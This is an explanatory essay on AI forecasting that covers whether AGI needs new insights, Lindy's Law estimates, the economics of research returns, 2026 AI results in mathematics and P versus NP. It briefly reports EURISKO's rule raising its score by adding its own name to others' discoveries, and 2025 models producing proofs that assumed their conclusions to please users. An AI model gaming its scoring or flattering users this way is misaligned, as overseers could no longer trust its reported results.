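Demski agrees with some of this, but expects "more of the same" to be enough. He describes how each change in training has raised the limit on what a model can learn. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people can write. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as a good answer. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raises it again, to whatever a computer can verify, which may be far beyond what people can do. He doesn't think this kind of progress needs deep insights that come once a century.

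The two also disagree about data. Language models need far more text than a child hears, and Demski once thought this was a basic limit of transformers, but the BabyLM Challenge changed his mind. Researchers in the contest trained transformers on about as much language as people learn from and reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski answered that the budgets were small, and that a larger effort might reach the level of GPT-4. So far, the contest has shown that models can use data more efficiently than they do now, but not that they can match people.

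Mateusz Bagiński, who attended an earlier live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole, because Demski can suggest a fix for each weakness critics name, but models probably have others nobody has noticed. Demski replied that AI developers can try again whenever they miss one. He also thinks AI can speed up the research that removes its remaining weaknesses without first matching every human ability. Benson-Tilsen accepts some acceleration but doubts that it will more than double the pace of the research that matters. In his view, a scientist is lucky to have even one important idea in a lifetime, and ten times as much free time won't produce ten times as many.

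Demski and Benson-Tilsen came closest to discussing how many insights are missing when Benson-Tilsen asked why Demski's forecast had two separate peaks. Demski thought superhuman AI would probably come before 2030, or else perhaps much later. Benson-Tilsen asked why it couldn't need a little more work on algorithms, or a moderate amount, or a lot, which would spread the forecast smoothly over many years. Demski answered that spending on computers can't keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030, and that if AI still falls short by then, deep learning is less likely to be the right approach. A commenter on the dialogue suggested asking how likely it is that AGI is only two insights away, and Benson-Tilsen replied that he had no idea how anyone could judge that.

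His doubt also weakens his own estimate of "several", which he admits rests mainly on a prior belief, much as one wouldn't expect a heap of steel to form a bridge by chance. Demski answers that people build bridges on purpose, so the comparison is weak evidence of how long a deliberate search will take. What counts as one step is as unclear for future progress as for past. Demski regards the training changes as more of the same, while Scott Alexander's history of AI, discussed below, treats them as landmark discoveries.

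### How long might a new paradigm take?

Some of the best-known researchers in deep learning think today's methods are not enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He said models generalise far worse than people do, and guessed that a system able to learn like a human was 5 to 20 years away. Both men have founded companies to look for better methods, so they have a stake in the answer, as do companies that sell language models.

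In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that even if LeCun and other sceptics are right, AGI may still be close. He uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If *T* years have passed since the last discovery of a given size, the form of the rule that fits his figures gives a probability of

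*T* / (*T* + *t*)

that at least another *t* years will pass before the next. Half the time, then, the wait is longer than *T*. There is a 25% chance that it is shorter than *T*/3, and a 25% chance that it is longer than 3*T*.

| Size of the discovery | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
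| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% chance of a discovery within three to five years, which is about when people who expect no new paradigm think AGI will arrive. This is a good answer to the claim that AGI must be far away because it needs a new idea. But the same rule gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another discovery like the transformer. Alexander expects a shorter wait than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI will increasingly help them.

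The forecast also depends on how many discoveries are missing. If AGI needs two as large as the transformer, and the rule applies to each independently, it would take nine years to reach a 25% chance of having both, instead of three years for one. This is because each has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). The forecast also changes with the discovery it starts from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes reasoning models, dated 2024, and starting from them would give a 25% chance of something equally large within eight months.

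He adds that companies have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried ideas they already had, before progress resumed where it left off and at the same rate. That resumption at the old rate is doubtful, because Alexander himself notes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies could give a new method enormous computing power at once. This overhang is a reason to expect progress faster than the old trend, perhaps even the jump that Tyre describes.

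### Have the announced gaps closed?

Recent results offer some tests of these views. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, reports that the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

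The near-zero score in March could have come from many small weaknesses rather than the lack of some basic ability to deal with new situations. Suppose a game requires ten correct deductions in a row. A model that gets each one right 59% of the time finishes about 0.5% of games, while one that gets each right 95% of the time finishes about 60%. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't work exactly like this, but the example shows how steady improvement can look like the sudden arrival of a missing ability.

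The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This is the score the foundation treats as comparable between companies. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Better software around the same model therefore closed much of the remaining gap. Astra and Opus 5 also continue existing lines of language models, which fits the view that ordinary improvements are enough. However, AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so an unpublished idea may have contributed.

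The result fits Demski's expectation that people would keep making tests like the earlier versions of ARC-AGI and developers would keep overcoming the weaknesses those tests exposed. Benson-Tilsen had already objected to benchmarks in 2025, so the result is less of a problem for him than it may appear. He argued that benchmarks favour short, similar tasks with clear signs of success, so they are poor evidence of general intelligence. He instead predicted that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't invent many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of 2025 after training on 1/300 as much data.

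Benson-Tilsen's prediction about mathematics already looks harder to defend than it did, although it was about inventing concepts, and a model can prove many theorems using concepts that people invented. In 2025, Demski complained that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually assumed what it was supposed to prove. He blamed training that rewards models for giving people what they ask for, and thought better training could fix it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes this check can't contain the error Demski described, although OpenAI warns that results without such proofs may be wrong. The weakness he found seems to have largely disappeared in little more than a year.

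The evidence on open-ended research favours him more. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This is a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since.

Byrnes predicted that language models would remain ordinary aids to productivity, like search engines and code editors, which is hard to reconcile with a single model having written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. He also predicted that they would never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. That prediction remains open, and it is a much better test of his claim than a benchmark, because a founder has to keep learning for years and nobody lists the problems in advance.

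## Can insights be found on demand?

Demski replied to Benson-Tilsen that people build bridges on purpose, which raises the question of whether they can find insights the same way. A town that pays for engineers and steel can expect its bridge within a few years. An insight is available on demand in the same sense if more effort reliably produces it within a predictable time. Effort has led to steady improvement in many fields, and in 2026 it led to AI solutions to many open mathematical problems, but it has rarely produced a particular insight by a particular date.

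### Three conditions

A search for an insight can fail because the insight doesn't exist, because reaching it costs too much, or because nobody recognises it.

Sometimes mathematics rules the insight out. Merge sort puts a million names in order with at most about 19 million comparisons. Each comparison has two outcomes, so at best it halves the number of orders still possible. A million names can be ordered in 1,000,000! ways (1 × 2 × 3 × ... × 1,000,000), so any method that sorts by comparing names needs at least log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million, comparisons in the worst case. A better method of this kind could reduce merge sort's maximum by only 2 or 3%.

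A blind search may never find an insight, even if one exists. Researchers succeed because they have some idea of where to look. Suppose an insight could be written as a 100-bit program. A computer that tried every such program would eventually find it, but there are about 10³⁰ of them, and at a billion per second the search would take 40 trillion years. Doubling the amount of computation would let the search cover programs only one bit longer.

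Recognizing an insight can take a quick calculation or a very expensive experiment. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, but a new way to train language models may show its value only in a large training run. A lab might have 10,000 ideas, one of them excellent, and a quick test that passes the excellent idea along with 1% of the others. That leaves about 101 candidates. If a full trial of each costs $1 million, the lab will spend about $50 million on average before it reaches the excellent one.

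An easy and reliable check makes it worthwhile to try many more candidates, which is why automated discovery has gone furthest in mathematics and programming.

### Research as repeated draws

Economists often model research as drawing ideas at random, most of them poor and a few excellent, and using the best one so far. Samuel Kortum based a theory of economic growth on this model in 1997. In such a model, the benefit of extra research depends on the tail of the distribution, which describes how quickly ideas become rarer as they get better.

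If the value of ideas has an exponential tail, the share worth more than *x* is e^(−*x*). Out of *n* draws, about *n* × e^(−*x*) will be worth more than *x*. The best draw is typically worth about ln *n*, the value of *x* at which that number equals 1. With a power-law tail of exponent 2, the share worth more than *x* is 1/*x*², and the best draw is typically worth about √*n*.

| Number of draws | Best idea, exponential tail | Best idea, power-law tail |
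|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 32,000 |

Going from a thousand draws to a million doubles the value of the best idea in one case and multiplies it by about 32 in the other. A lab whose AI could test a thousand times as many ideas would therefore gain either a moderate improvement or an enormous one. It might not know which to expect, because it can learn little from a thousand past ideas about how good a one-in-a-million idea would be.

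Kortum argued that steady growth needs a power-law (Pareto) tail. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that an exponential tail is enough if new ideas are combinations of old ones. If each ingredient is either in or out, *N* ingredients make 2^*N* recipes, so ten make 1,024 and twenty make 1,048,576. With an exponential tail, the best recipe is worth about ln(2^*N*), or 0.69 × *N*. If the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage each year, so does the value of the best recipe.

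This also suggests that one very general discovery might add little. A twenty-first ingredient that could go into any existing recipe would double the number of recipes, but most of the new recipes would be no better than the old ones. With an exponential tail, the best value would rise by only 0.69, or about 5%.

As ingredients are added, the number of possible recipes soon exceeds what anyone could test. Jones notes in a set of slides that a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. About 266 ingredients would be enough. An AI that could rule out bad recipes with little effort would help a great deal. The economist Teng asks whether recombining old ideas sustains growth or crowds out fundamentally new ones, and there is still little empirical evidence on this.

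### More effort does not fix the date

In the draws model, if the draws are independent, the chance that the *n*th is the best so far is 1/*n*, whatever the tail. We should therefore expect about seven new records between the thousandth draw and the millionth. The improvements are much larger with the power-law tail, where each record typically multiplies the best value by about 1.65, than with the exponential tail, where each adds about 1 on average.

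After *n* draws, the chance that the next *m* bring no new record is *n*/(*n* + *m*). Alexander used the same formula for the wait until the next paradigm, with years in place of draws. A lab that has tried 1,000 ideas therefore has a 25% chance of beating its best within the next 333, and a 25% chance of needing over 3,000 more.

Hiring ten times as many researchers makes all these waits ten times shorter, but the unlucky quarter of labs still wait at least nine times as long as the lucky quarter. The date of a discovery is therefore no easier to predict, relative to the length of the wait. The total wait becomes predictable only when many discoveries are needed, as in Hanson's example of a technology that needs a hundred of them.

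Real research is less blind than the search in this model. People learn from failures, and one success often shows them where to look for the next, which shortens the wait. But good ideas also run out as people search a field, and the model doesn't account for this because its distribution is fixed.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. It also finds falling productivity per researcher in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole.

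Feedback in such a field can still accelerate, even when each new step needs more people than the last. The 18-fold increase in research effort is only about four doublings, and chip density doubled more than twenty times over the same period. That gives an *r* (returns to research) of about 5, far above the 1 that accelerating feedback requires. For the US economy as a whole, the same study implies an *r* of only about a third.

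Compilers improved much less than chips. *Why AI may not foom* cites a measured gain of 3.3-fold to 8.1-fold from thirty years of compiler research, depending on the type of program. Proebsting's rough estimate was fourfold. The post suggests that compilers are hard to improve on average because they have to handle so many different programs.

For AI software, the estimates fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's central estimate in 2025 was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI found about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose improvement is unusually well documented. Much of the uncertainty comes from measuring past progress. The table assumes, for illustration, that cumulative research on language models grew a thousandfold (ten doublings) between 2012 and 2023.

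| Estimate of the gain in efficiency | Gain | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 22,000-fold | 1.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the scale of 2023 | 3,360-fold | 1.2 |
| A tenth of Ho and colleagues' figure, as Whitfill suggests | 2,200-fold | 1.1 |
| Gains that Gundlach and colleagues found without the transformer's growing advantage | 76-fold | 0.6 |

If research input grew only a hundredfold, all these values of *r* would be 50% higher. The record is therefore consistent with both accelerating and fading feedback, even before accounting for what AI would change.

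Critics of the higher estimates point out that research input includes computers as well as people. Labs increased both together, so we can't tell from the record what would happen if AI multiplied the thinking but not the number of chips. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of their product. A hundred times as much thinking then gives only ten times as much research, and an *r* of 1.2 has the effect of 0.6.

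The usual answer is that more efficient methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if small experiments are informative, but less well for ideas like the transformer, whose advantage appears mainly at scale, because the experiments needed to test them have to grow along with the best models.

In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on spending by leading AI companies to test whether researchers and computing power can replace each other. One version of their analysis found that they easily can. A second version, which accounted for the growing size of leading models, found almost no scope for replacing one with the other. The data cover too few companies and years to determine which version is right.

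### Programs that search for programs

EURISKO, Lenat's attempt in the early 1980s to automate discovery, had trouble with two of the three conditions.

Lenat's earlier program, AM, looked for mathematical concepts by making small changes to definitions written in the programming language Lisp. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown explained that this had worked because many mathematical concepts have very short definitions in Lisp, so a small change often produces another meaningful concept. EURISKO applied the same method to its own rules of thumb, but these were longer programs, and a small change usually broke them. Lenat spent most of his effort designing a language in which the rules could be changed and still work.

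EURISKO did make some sensible changes. For example, it began with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to cases close to the extremes. But it was poor at judging its own progress. One rule earned a high score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat had to remove bad rules by hand.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, had better tools for both proposing changes and testing them. Its language models suggest changes to a program that are far more likely to work than random ones. A separate program then runs and scores each new version, and the system keeps the best versions as starting points for the next round. On about fifty open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

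AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying grids of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids using 49 multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 and works for complex numbers. Both methods work on larger grids when applied repeatedly. For 1,024 × 1,024 grids, the new one uses about 10% fewer multiplications ((48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90), although the running time of practical programs also depends on other factors.

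The improvements Google used were also modest. AlphaEvolve made one important operation in training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. These savings are useful at Google's size, but finishing a training run 1% sooner does very little to speed up the next discovery.

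### How many open problems can computing power solve?

In 2026 AI companies tried the same approach on famous mathematical problems. The best evidence of how much computing this takes comes from OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

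That is roughly one group of results for every eleven problems. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each group took the equivalent of about 32 hours, which is very little time for research mathematics. But OpenAI did not publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims about single agents solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can reproduce the results.

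A more controlled test gave a lower rate. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős on a fixed budget, or about 3%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the models, budgets and problems differed. In both cases, though, the company could expect to solve some problems in a large batch but couldn't promise to solve any particular one. Ten times the budget wouldn't necessarily solve ten times as many, since the problems that remain are usually harder.

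OpenAI also concentrated its resources on one famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, and OpenAI announced on 8 September that its system had proved it can. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the company said 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent.

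OpenAI had unusually good reason to expect success in this apparent case of insight on demand. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on such problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. The rumour implied that a solution existed and that an AI system could reach it. An academic working with an Anthropic researcher also suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

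The dates were very hard to predict for anyone outside the companies. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, might come in 2050. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that expert forecasters gave AI only a 10% chance of solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, which include Navier–Stokes and Riemann. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

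The forecasts underestimated automated discovery. But solving a problem unexpectedly does not show that a company could have predicted when it would solve it. There is also no public list of the famous problems on which AI companies spent large sums and failed.

### Missing effort or a missing idea?

The physicist Edward Witten distinguishes problems that need more work from problems that need a new idea. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, rests on a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten saw great complexity in Balaban's programme but no obvious obstacle. He believes ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s.

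If he is right, people could have had this result on demand decades ago, but nobody paid for nine more mathematicians like Balaban. AI now supplies that kind of labour cheaply. The second half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows of no comparable starting point for that half and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

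The mathematical physicist Peter Woit is harsher. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he denies that OpenAI has solved half of the problem and finds few new ideas in its material, though he thinks AI agents should be useful tools for such work. He and Witten disagree about how much OpenAI achieved, but both regard the part that needs a new idea as unsolved.

The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Alpöge chose the general approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then got further than he had and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that Alpöge is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Nobody can say how much of the result was a new idea until someone understands those parts.

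### A proof that nobody understands

Mathematics has the best test of any field for recognizing a solution. Lean, a proof checker, confirms that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. But the events of 2026 showed that people still have to confirm that the proven statement is the one they wanted.

On 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the Lean language and its main library, certified both the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and its proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize.

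The Navier–Stokes case is less clear. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that OpenAI's Lean code does not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result in November, but when they announced it they had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

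The committee of physicists that examined the Yang–Mills proof had a similar difficulty. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed, but also found that the submission did not properly credit earlier work.

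Most of the 722 manuscripts have had much less attention. Neal McBurnett (2026, *After the heroes*) downloaded all the Lean proofs that OpenAI had provided and checked them for internal consistency, but says he did not understand any of them. His check would catch a faulty step, but it could not show that the theorem proved in Lean is the one in the accompanying paper, or that the theorem matters.

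None of these checks measures how widely an idea applies. Lean would accept a proof whether its central trick opened up a new branch of mathematics or never worked on another problem, and the certificates would look the same. Checking a solution is therefore much easier than recognising an insight, whose value becomes clear only when people or machines use it on other problems.

### When AI works on AI

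In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes improving AI. *Understanding AI* raises the opposite possibility, that the skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. The answer depends a lot on how testable AI research is.

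Some algorithmic improvements clearly can be found on demand. Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up the code that trains a small language model. A model from May 2025 achieved about a threefold speedup, and one from spring 2026 achieved about 52-fold. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Like AlphaEvolve's tasks, this one has a number to improve and a quick way to measure it.

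But the starting code left a lot of room for improvement. AlphaEvolve's better operation saved 1% on Gemini's real training run, which experts had already tuned. The systems were a year apart, so better models may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably the same effect as in the speedrun, where improvements became small once competitors had worked on every part of the program.

Open-ended research has no such score. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the original authors rejected both results, and a later trial of one of the questions with another company's model had a similar outcome. These trials are few, but they suggest that agents can carry out a research plan before they can reliably judge which results are worth having.

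In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback from AI into AI research was still too weak to sustain itself, which in terms of the chain reaction means that *k* was still below 1. This is compatible with what Anthropic and Google have reported, since a large gain on one task may be a small gain for a whole laboratory. The conclusion is also specific to that date. If AI takes over more of a laboratory's work, the same gain on each task will produce a larger gain for the whole laboratory.

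### Insights or single solutions?

Yudkowsky counts a solved problem as an insight only if it makes a range of other problems easier to solve. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying grids of numbers meets this definition because it applies wherever people multiply large grids, but it reduces the work only slightly. Most of AlphaEvolve's other mathematical results, such as better ways to pack shapes, are answers to single questions.

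Some of OpenAI's claimed results would each solve several problems. In October, for example, the company announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* reports that the proof would also settle two other well-known conjectures, Kakeya's and Stein's. All three belong to the same part of mathematics, and mathematicians already knew how they were connected.

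The Riemann hypothesis seems to have a much wider range, because a proof would establish the many published results that assume it. But mathematicians have already derived those results, so a proof would save less effort than their number suggests.

Testing whether a number is prime is a good example. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test that is guaranteed to work if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. For a number with 300 digits, the guarantee requires up to about 950,000 checks. Everyday software instead runs a few dozen random checks and accepts a negligible chance of error. Alpöge's proof is meant to cover the generalised hypothesis too. If it does, Miller's guarantee no longer depends on an assumption, but computers won't find primes any faster as a result.

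Mathematicians hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would give them a method. Tao said in March that they prize the problem partly because they expected a proof to require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between existing kinds. After the proof appeared, The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quoted him as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), arguing that something shouldn't count as a proof if it gives people no understanding.

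This may change as people work through the proof. It began as 17 million lines of Lean code, and one team has already reduced it to about 76,000, according to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026). Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin," defending Alpöge for releasing the proof.

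For a takeoff, whether people understand the method matters less than whether anyone, including an AI, can use it again. AI companies could test this. For example, most of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI tried appear to remain unsolved, and the company could run its model on those twice, once with the methods of the Riemann proof and once without. If the model solved 300 with the methods and 100 without, the proof would contain an insight that helps with about 200 further problems. If it solved 100 both times, the proof would so far have solved only one problem.

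The strongest candidate for an insight may be whatever made the models so good at mathematics. A training method that leads to hundreds of solutions in different fields governs a very wide range of problems, and the proofs are examples of what it makes easier to produce. But OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models for their best-known results, so outsiders can't tell whether a new idea produced them or whether developers only gave known methods more computing power.

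## What would a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems make possible?

A fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would solve almost any puzzle whose solutions a computer can quickly check. Whoever had it could prove any theorem with a reasonably short proof, break nearly all encryption, and find the smallest program that passes a given test. Unlike the AI systems of 2026, the algorithm would solve any such problem with a short enough solution on demand. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists, but it is worth studying as the extreme case of an insight.

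### Finding a solution and checking one

SAT (short for satisfiability) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. Here is a small formula with three variables:

(*a* or *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or *b*) and (not *b* or *c*)

Each bracket is a condition, and all three must hold. If *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, the first condition holds because *c* is true, the second because *a* is false, and the third because *b* is false, so the answer is yes. Adding a fourth condition, (not *c*), forces *c* to be false. The third condition then forces *b* to be false, and the second forces *a* to be false. The first condition then fails, so the answer is no.

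Anyone can confirm a "yes" by putting the values into the formula and checking it in one pass. Confirming a "no" may mean ruling out every combination of values. Three variables have eight combinations, and each additional variable doubles that number. In the small example, a chain of forced choices made it unnecessary to try every combination, but nobody knows a shortcut that is fast for every formula.

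P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time if someone supplies a solution. SAT is in NP because a computer can quickly check whether given values of the variables satisfy the formula. Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* gives the example of an author planning a book tour on a budget. There are far too many possible routes to try, but if an agent sends a list of flights, the author only has to check the cities and add up the fares.

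Every problem in P is also in NP, since one way to check an answer is to solve the problem again. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

A fast algorithm for deciding whether an NP-complete problem has a solution would also let us find one. For example, if we know that a logical formula can be made true, we can set its first variable to true and check whether the rest can still be satisfied. If it can't, the first variable must be false. We then keep that value and repeat the step for each remaining variable. A formula with 100 variables takes at most 101 checks, including the initial check that a solution exists.

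### One algorithm for thousands of problems

SAT matters because people can translate many other problems into it. Suppose you want to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. Each country gets three variables, which for France are "France is red", "France is green" and "France is blue". One condition per country requires at least one of its three variables to be true. For every border, three more conditions forbid the two countries from both being red, both green or both blue. A map with 30 countries and 70 borders becomes a formula with 90 variables and 240 conditions, and any values that make the formula true give a colouring of the map.

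In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP translates into SAT. The translation turns the program that checks solutions into a formula. The formula has one variable for each bit of the computer's memory at each step, and short conditions that make each bit follow from the bits of the step before. A final condition requires the program to accept. The unknown solution occupies some of the bits at the start, so any values that make the formula true include a solution that passes the check.

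A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it efficiently. After Cook's proof, researchers translated SAT into one problem after another. *P Versus NP* describes these translations as a tree with SAT at the top. A fast method for any problem in the tree gives a fast method for the one above it, and so eventually for SAT and everything else in NP. Thousands of problems are now known to be NP-complete, including three-colouring a map, fitting boxes into a given number of trucks, solving sudoku on grids of any size, and finding a given number of people in a social network who are all friends with each other.

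Translating a problem into SAT often makes it larger. A program that checks solutions using 10,000 bits of memory for 10,000 steps becomes a formula with about 100 million variables. If a SAT algorithm needed *n*² steps for *n* variables, solving this formula would take 10¹⁶ steps, or nearly four months at a billion steps a second. Better translations can be much smaller, but an algorithm that can solve every problem in NP won't necessarily solve all of them quickly.

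A fast SAT algorithm would apply to a wider range of problems than any other insight anyone has described. Calculus applies to problems about continuous change, and merge sort sorts lists. A fast SAT algorithm would apply to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, including problems nobody has thought of yet.

### Why P = NP would not be enough

Running in polynomial time doesn't determine whether an algorithm is practical to use. The table compares how many steps several possible SAT algorithms would need for a formula with 100 variables.

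| Steps for *n* variables | Polynomial time? | Steps for 100 variables | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^*n* (every combination) | No | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| *n*² | Yes | 10,000 | 10 microseconds |
| *n*⁴ | Yes | 100 million | 0.1 seconds |
| *n*^100 | Yes | 10²⁰⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁸³ years |
| 2^1000 × *n* | Yes | 10³⁰³ | 3 × 10²⁸⁶ years |
| *n*^(log₂ *n*) | No | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 hours |

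An algorithm that took *n*^100 steps would prove that P = NP, but on the 100-variable formula it would be far slower than trying every combination. *Reasons to care* (2013) raises similar cases, including 2^1000 × *n*, which grows only in proportion to the size of the formula but is impossibly large even for a small one. *could we have felt evidence for sdp p* (2014) points out that SAT might need *n* to the power 2^1000 steps. It also points out that P might differ from NP even if SAT takes only about *n*^(log *n*) steps, which is few enough to solve the 100-variable formula in an afternoon.

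Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, accepts that a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow to use, but thinks this is rare. In *P ?= NP* (2017), he observes that most of the problems in P that researchers care about take linear, quadratic or cubic time. When the first polynomial method for a problem takes *n*⁶ or *n*¹⁰ steps, later work often lowers the power, or the method turns out to run faster in practice than anyone can guarantee. This is good evidence about the problems people have already solved, but weaker evidence about SAT, which no one has solved in polynomial time and which might also be unusual in requiring a high power.

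Someone would also have to know the algorithm, because a mathematician could in principle prove that P = NP without supplying a method that anyone could run. The discovery that matters for a takeoff is therefore a known algorithm whose running time grows as a low power of the input size, without an enormous constant factor. The consequences below all depend on such an algorithm.

### Finding proofs

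The most certain consequence is the automation of mathematical proof, which the logician Kurt Gödel described in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann (*Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, 1956). Gödel considered a machine that decides whether a mathematical statement has a proof *n* symbols long. The machine could do this by trying every string of *n* symbols, but Gödel wanted to know how quickly the best possible machine could do it. If the number of steps grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*², he wrote, machines could replace all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions except the choice of axioms. A mathematician could choose *n* so large that if the machine found no proof, "there would be no point in thinking further about the problem".

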